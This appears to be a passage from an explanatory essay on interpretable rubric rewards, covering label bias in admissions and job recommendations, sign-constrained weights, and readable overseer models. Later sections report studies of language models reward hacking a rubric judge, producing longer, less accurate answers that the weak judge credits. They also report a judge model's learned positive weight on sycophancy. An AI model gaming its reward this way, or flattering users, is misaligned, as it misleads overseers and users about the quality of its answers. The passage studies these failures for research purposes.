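A rubric can also keep a bias out of the reward by giving the model no way to express it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct, then raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. For a model that learns from the altered scores,

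bias towards men = bias when trained on the correct scores + 2b × leak

The bias is how much higher the model scores an application when its names, pronouns and similar cues are male instead of female. The leak is how much those cues change the probability, estimated from the information the model receives, that the applicant is male. The leak was 0.91 for an ordinary black-box representation of the text, so an alteration of b = 1 adds about 1.8 points to the male version of the same application. At b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth.

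The alternative model used 396 named measures that a language model had extracted from the applications, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of references. Hardly any of these change with the applicant's name, so the leak was close to zero and the model showed virtually no bias. The black-box model predicted the correct scores worse but the altered scores better, so an auditor who compared the two models on held-out altered scores would have chosen the biased one.

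Gaebler and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. A model reads about a person and recommends one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. In the original preferences, 52–58% of the preferred answers matched the gender stereotype. They reversed a growing share of the remaining preferences until every preferred answer matched it. They then trained five neural reward models and the rubric reward on the altered preferences, and used each to choose training answers.

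Models trained with the neural rewards made more stereotyped recommendations as the injected bias increased. They also recommended films by gender more often, though their training included no films. With the rubric reward, recommendations changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their group, but it doesn't record which group benefits. Suppose a person's description, with the name removed, fits the job of dental hygienist better than electrician. Recommending electrician then counts as different treatment whether the person is called Michael or Ashley, but it follows the stereotype only for Michael. Labels that always favour the stereotype therefore push the item's weight up in Michael's case and down in Ashley's.

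The comparison somewhat favoured the rubric because its weights also had to fit about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, while the neural reward models' extra training consisted entirely of job preferences. That may explain part of the difference. The rubric's protection against the bias also depends on what it leaves out. An item such as "recommends a job that suits the person's gender" would have allowed the rubric to learn the bias, though an auditor reading the list would probably notice it.

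### What a sign constraint assumes

For developers who don't want to check 89 weights by hand, Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. Its results were similar to those of the unconstrained version.

The constraint is a small assumption about rater error. Under it, feedback can show how much a behaviour matters, but any evidence that a bad behaviour is good counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, since the rankings can't confirm it. Gaebler and colleagues left the two items on political arguments unconstrained, presumably because people disagree about which direction is desirable.

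Sign constraints don't correct errors in the size of a weight. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service, which may be more common among female applicants. Labels biased against women could then give public service too little weight. If the right weight is 0.5 and the bias lowers it to 0.2, the constraint has no effect. If the bias lowers it to −0.2, the constraint raises it only to zero. Similarly, a sign constraint could remove Gemma's reward for sycophancy but would not add a penalty. The fit might also compensate by raising the weight on something that tends to accompany sycophancy, such as warmth.

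Even an unconstrained weight is harder to interpret than it looks, because it can reflect something the rubric leaves out. Isley and colleagues' black-box model scored female versions of applications 0.67 points higher even when trained on the correct scores. The officers' scores showed virtually no such bias once the model had more information about past academic performance, so gender had probably been a proxy for that information. Gemma's positive weight might likewise reflect some unmeasured quality of the sycophantic answers.

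A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a criterion's effect on a comparison is its weight times the difference in scores. If two answers differ by 0.1 on accuracy and by 2 on formatting, accuracy with a weight of 1.0 adds only 0.1, while formatting with a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6. In the paper's experiments, using each criterion's official importance as its weight gave worse results than equal weights in four of ten settings and the same results in two.

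### A readable reward and a readable overseer model

A readable reward shows what the system values, while a readable overseer model shows why the developer took the feedback as evidence for those values. In the earlier length example, a rubric that scored quality and length separately could show the raters' bonus for length, 0.4 per 100 words, as a weight. Setting that weight to zero gives the same corrected ranking as an overseer model with a length bias of 0.4.

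The bias term, however, assumes that raters overrate length, which an auditor can test with calibration pairs. Removing the weight doesn't require that assumption, because the developer has decided not to reward length, whatever raters think of it. If users do benefit from longer answers, the bias term is wrong, but a developer could still remove the weight, for instance to save reading time.

A system can have a detailed model of the overseer without a readable reward, or the reverse. Lang and colleagues' belief matrix describes what raters thought had happened, but the reward it helps to train can be an unreadable neural network. The rubric reward is readable, but its overseer model assumes only that better answers tend to rank higher. Developers could combine the two approaches, for example by fitting rubric weights to votes that each have their own β.

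### Training harder against a rubric

Gaebler and colleagues' models only imitated answers from a fixed set of candidates. In full reinforcement learning, a model writes new answers and can find some that score well for the wrong reasons. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in small language models trained on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own weighted rubric, and a language model judged whether an answer met each criterion.

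With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while scores from three much stronger models levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The judge often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a claim that the answer only implied. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed at 15–21%.

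This matters for the sycophancy and gender experiments because each model there was its own judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the stronger models on about 90% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a relative of Qwen3 14B, agreed on only 62% in medicine and 68% in science, mostly because it credited criteria that answers hadn't met. The rubrics were different, and Gaebler and colleagues gave their judges worked examples, so those judges may have had lower error rates.

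A good judge can't make up for a criterion that nobody wrote. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
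| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The constitution's rubric is probably less vulnerable to this, since it includes many items for undesirable behaviour, but nobody has tested it under full reinforcement learning.

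Correcting one weight can also shift the bias to a behaviour that the rubric doesn't cover. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a penalty on length made answers shorter but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper proves that a successful correction and one that shifts the bias can produce identical results in every test on a fixed set of answers. An auditor therefore has to examine what the model writes after training as well as the new weights.

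The other large gap is the lack of human feedback. The models themselves produced the rankings, so the positive weight on sycophancy reflects Gemma's judgements, not people's. Gaebler and colleagues compared their reward with neural reward models, several of which had learned from human preferences. On requests where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rankings for Gemma and Qwen agreed with those of the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with each other, but agreement was lower for GPT-OSS. Agreement was also lower on the other tasks. They caution that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, because the neural models may have learned people's biases.

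The same linear model could be fitted to human votes, much as Movva and colleagues did with the features they found in preference data. But people overlook things that a judge with a checklist is told to look for. If accuracy then got a low weight, the weight alone wouldn't show whether the raters cared little about accuracy or couldn't check the facts.
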